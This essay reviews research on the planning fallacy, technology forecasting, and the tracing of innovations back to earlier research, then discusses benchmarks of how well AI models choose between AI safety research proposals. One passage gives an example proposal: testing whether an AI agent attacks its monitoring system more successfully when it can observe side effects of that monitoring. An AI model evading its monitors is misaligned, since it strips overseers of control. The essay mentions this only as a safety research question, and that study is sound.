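If people leave steps out of their estimates, having them list the steps first should help. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested this in five experiments in 2004. They asked people how long it would take to do their holiday shopping, get ready for a date, format a document or prepare food. Some participants first divided the task into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking. They gave longer estimates in all five experiments. Their estimates were also more accurate for formatting and preparing food, the tasks for which the researchers measured actual times. Unpacking had a greater effect on tasks with more parts.

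In a University of Waterloo thesis, Moher writes that one reason for the planning fallacy is that people have an incomplete idea of the steps required. The underlying theory comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who found that people judge an event more likely when its description names its parts. In one of their studies, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death would have a natural cause. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

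This is consistent with the result for fault trees, although one experiment suggests that listing parts helps and the other that it misleads. Suppose a research project has five parts that a team can name, which take four months each, and a sixth that nobody has thought of, which takes six, so the project will take 26 months. The team might estimate 15 months if asked for a single number, and 20 after listing the five parts, which is closer but still six months too low. The mechanics' estimates suggest that the team won't add much time for parts missing from its list. The team may also trust the new number more because it can see where the number came from, though Kruger and Evans didn't set out to test that.

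A tree should therefore improve a plan most when people know the steps but wouldn't otherwise think of them. Software projects are more like research than shopping trips are. In a 2004 study by Magne Jørgensen, seven teams of software professionals estimated the work in real projects, either as a whole or by adding up estimates of the parts. Adding up the parts generally worked better, but estimating the whole could be accurate when the team remembered a very similar project.

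Some later attempts were less successful. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned online workers to two surveys, one of which had them unpack a to-do list. Unpacking did not reduce the planning fallacy. One study is weak evidence against five experiments and a good theory, but it suggests that unpacking does not always help.

In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened people's estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events such as traffic. If this holds up, it's bad news for research trees, because many of their largest uncertainties come from not knowing some fact, such as whether networks store concepts in superposition. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

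The direction in which people plan may also affect their predictions. Jessica Wiese, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin compared planning backward from the goal with planning forward and with planning in whatever order people liked. In the four experiments in *Backward planning* (2016), people who planned backward predicted later finishing times. In the one experiment that followed people to the end of the task, backward planners' predictions were also less biased. Backward planners seemed to pay more attention to obstacles and interruptions, and noticed steps they might otherwise have missed.

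This is the best experimental support for backchaining, but only for estimating when a task will be finished. The participants already knew roughly what their tasks involved, whereas alignment researchers who backchain are mostly trying to discover what the steps are. Working backward may help them notice an obstacle they already half know about, but it can't reveal one that nobody understands yet.

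### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Students' deadlines are days or weeks away, whereas a research tree may cover decades of work. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel of eight people judge the list, and they decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, a much higher share than in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the cost and power of electronics, which a forecaster in 1967 could extend.

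In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues scored old forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine characteristics, including the method and how far ahead the forecast was, were related to accuracy. Only the method and the time span had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Forecasts for the near future did better than distant ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones. But a larger share of the events that experts predicted did eventually happen. Expert judgment therefore seemed better for predicting whether something would happen, while extending trends seemed better for predicting when.

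The forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, unlike the students' predictions. This may be partly because forecasters usually predict what other people will do, while the students predicted their own work. Planners making a roadmap do both, since they estimate when they and everyone else will finish.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Many old forecasts are so vague that scorers have to decide what they meant, and Fye's team found that government documents needed the most interpretation. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such studies in 2019 for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought they revealed little about long-range forecasting because few of the original forecasts were exact or included probabilities. A forecast that calls something "very likely" can't be compared fairly with one that gives it a 60% chance.

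A more recent test avoided this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, for the probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the AI specialists at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result alone doesn't prove the forecasts were unreasonable, but the participants also underestimated AI progress on other benchmarks.

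In safety planning, this error would compound the planning fallacy. Suppose a team expects to finish a safety tool in three years and expects the AI that requires it in five. If the tool takes five years and the AI arrives in three, the tool will be two years late instead of two years early. Trend forecasts can help predict when the AI will arrive, because computing power and benchmark scores have long records. They help much less in predicting when the tool will be finished, because most nodes in an alignment tree have no measure to extrapolate.

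### Tracing innovations back to earlier research

People have also tried to learn which research deserves support by starting from finished inventions and looking for the work behind them. Two famous American projects did this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions about undirected research, which scientists do to understand something and not to meet a practical need:

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
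|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Starting points | about 20 weapon systems | five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill |
| How far back it looked | about 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Research events found | 710 | 341 |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | about 70% |

The time windows account for much of the difference. In the TRACES histories, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and applied research and development came later. A study that looked back only 20 years would have missed much of the undirected research but included nearly all the engineering.

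The window can't explain everything, because some undirected research in TRACES was recent enough to fall within it. Hindsight's teams also compared each weapon with an older one that did a similar job and looked for the advances that made the new one better. For example, they would count an improved alloy in a new aircraft but not the theory of flight, since the older aircraft relied on it too. The TRACES researchers started from complete innovations and included early science that had made them possible. The choice of cases also mattered, since an agency that pays for basic science had more reason to study the contraceptive pill than a torpedo.

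Both methods also leave out failures, which is a more serious limitation for planners. Suppose 95% of all research projects are undirected and 5% are directed, and a history finds that 70% of the projects behind successful inventions were undirected. An average directed project would have been about eight times as likely to contribute, even though the history would make undirected research look more productive. To measure this difference, researchers would have to sample projects at the start and follow all of them, including those that led nowhere.

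The two projects help explain the disagreement between Richard Ngo and Google DeepMind's interpretability team. If alignment were like the TRACES innovations, most of the undirected research that could help within DeepMind's 10 years or Anthropic's 18 months would already exist, and new curiosity-driven work would become useful mainly after both deadlines. That would support both the teams' choices, given their goals, and Ngo's claim that people who judge research over 10 years will undervalue open-ended work. But AI research moves much faster than medicine or electronics did in the early twentieth century. Tools that auditors could use came a few years after the first work on superposition, so a gap of 20 to 30 years is probably too long for this field.

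### Choosing between projects

Even if a dependency tree's arrows are correct, someone still has to choose among many possible projects at each node. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make such choices, using a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from questions that could have inspired 93 real proposals. One proposal was to measure whether an AI agent attacks its monitoring system more successfully if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt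 strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Even the 60% could be mostly luck, because if all 19 models in the main comparison had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability.

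Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had been instructed not to focus on that. A team choosing between two ways to reach the same node would be comparing proposals that answer the same question, and there the model did worse than a coin toss, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

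The comparison with humans is also less direct than it appears from the scores of 77% and 60%. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their scores, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

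For planning, the researchers' disagreement matters more than the models' scores. Before the discussions, and with low-confidence judgments included, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix. More came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or different views of what matters. A funder would learn more from a tree that marks such disagreements than from one drawn by a single researcher, however experienced.

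Agreement doesn't show that the preferred project was better, since nobody carried out the proposals. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues instead used pairs of ideas that researchers had already tested against each other. On ideas about language processing, human experts picked the one that had worked better 48.9% of the time, while a model trained on earlier results picked it 64.4% of the time. So experts can agree quite well on selected pairs and still do no better than chance at predicting which idea will work, although the two studies used different people and different kinds of proposal.

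Models look much stronger when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The study measured efficiency by how much compute a model needed to match the score of the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

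Sherburn had already chosen the problems and the way to score them, and TASTE leaves both open. Once a team has a proxy task, an AI model may therefore be better than the team's staff at deciding which experiment to run next. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell which nodes belong in the tree. A direct test would give models and researchers the same half-finished trees from 2022, with later results hidden, and count how many of the missing nodes and false arrows each found. The models would have to be trained only on text from before 2022, or they might remember the answers.
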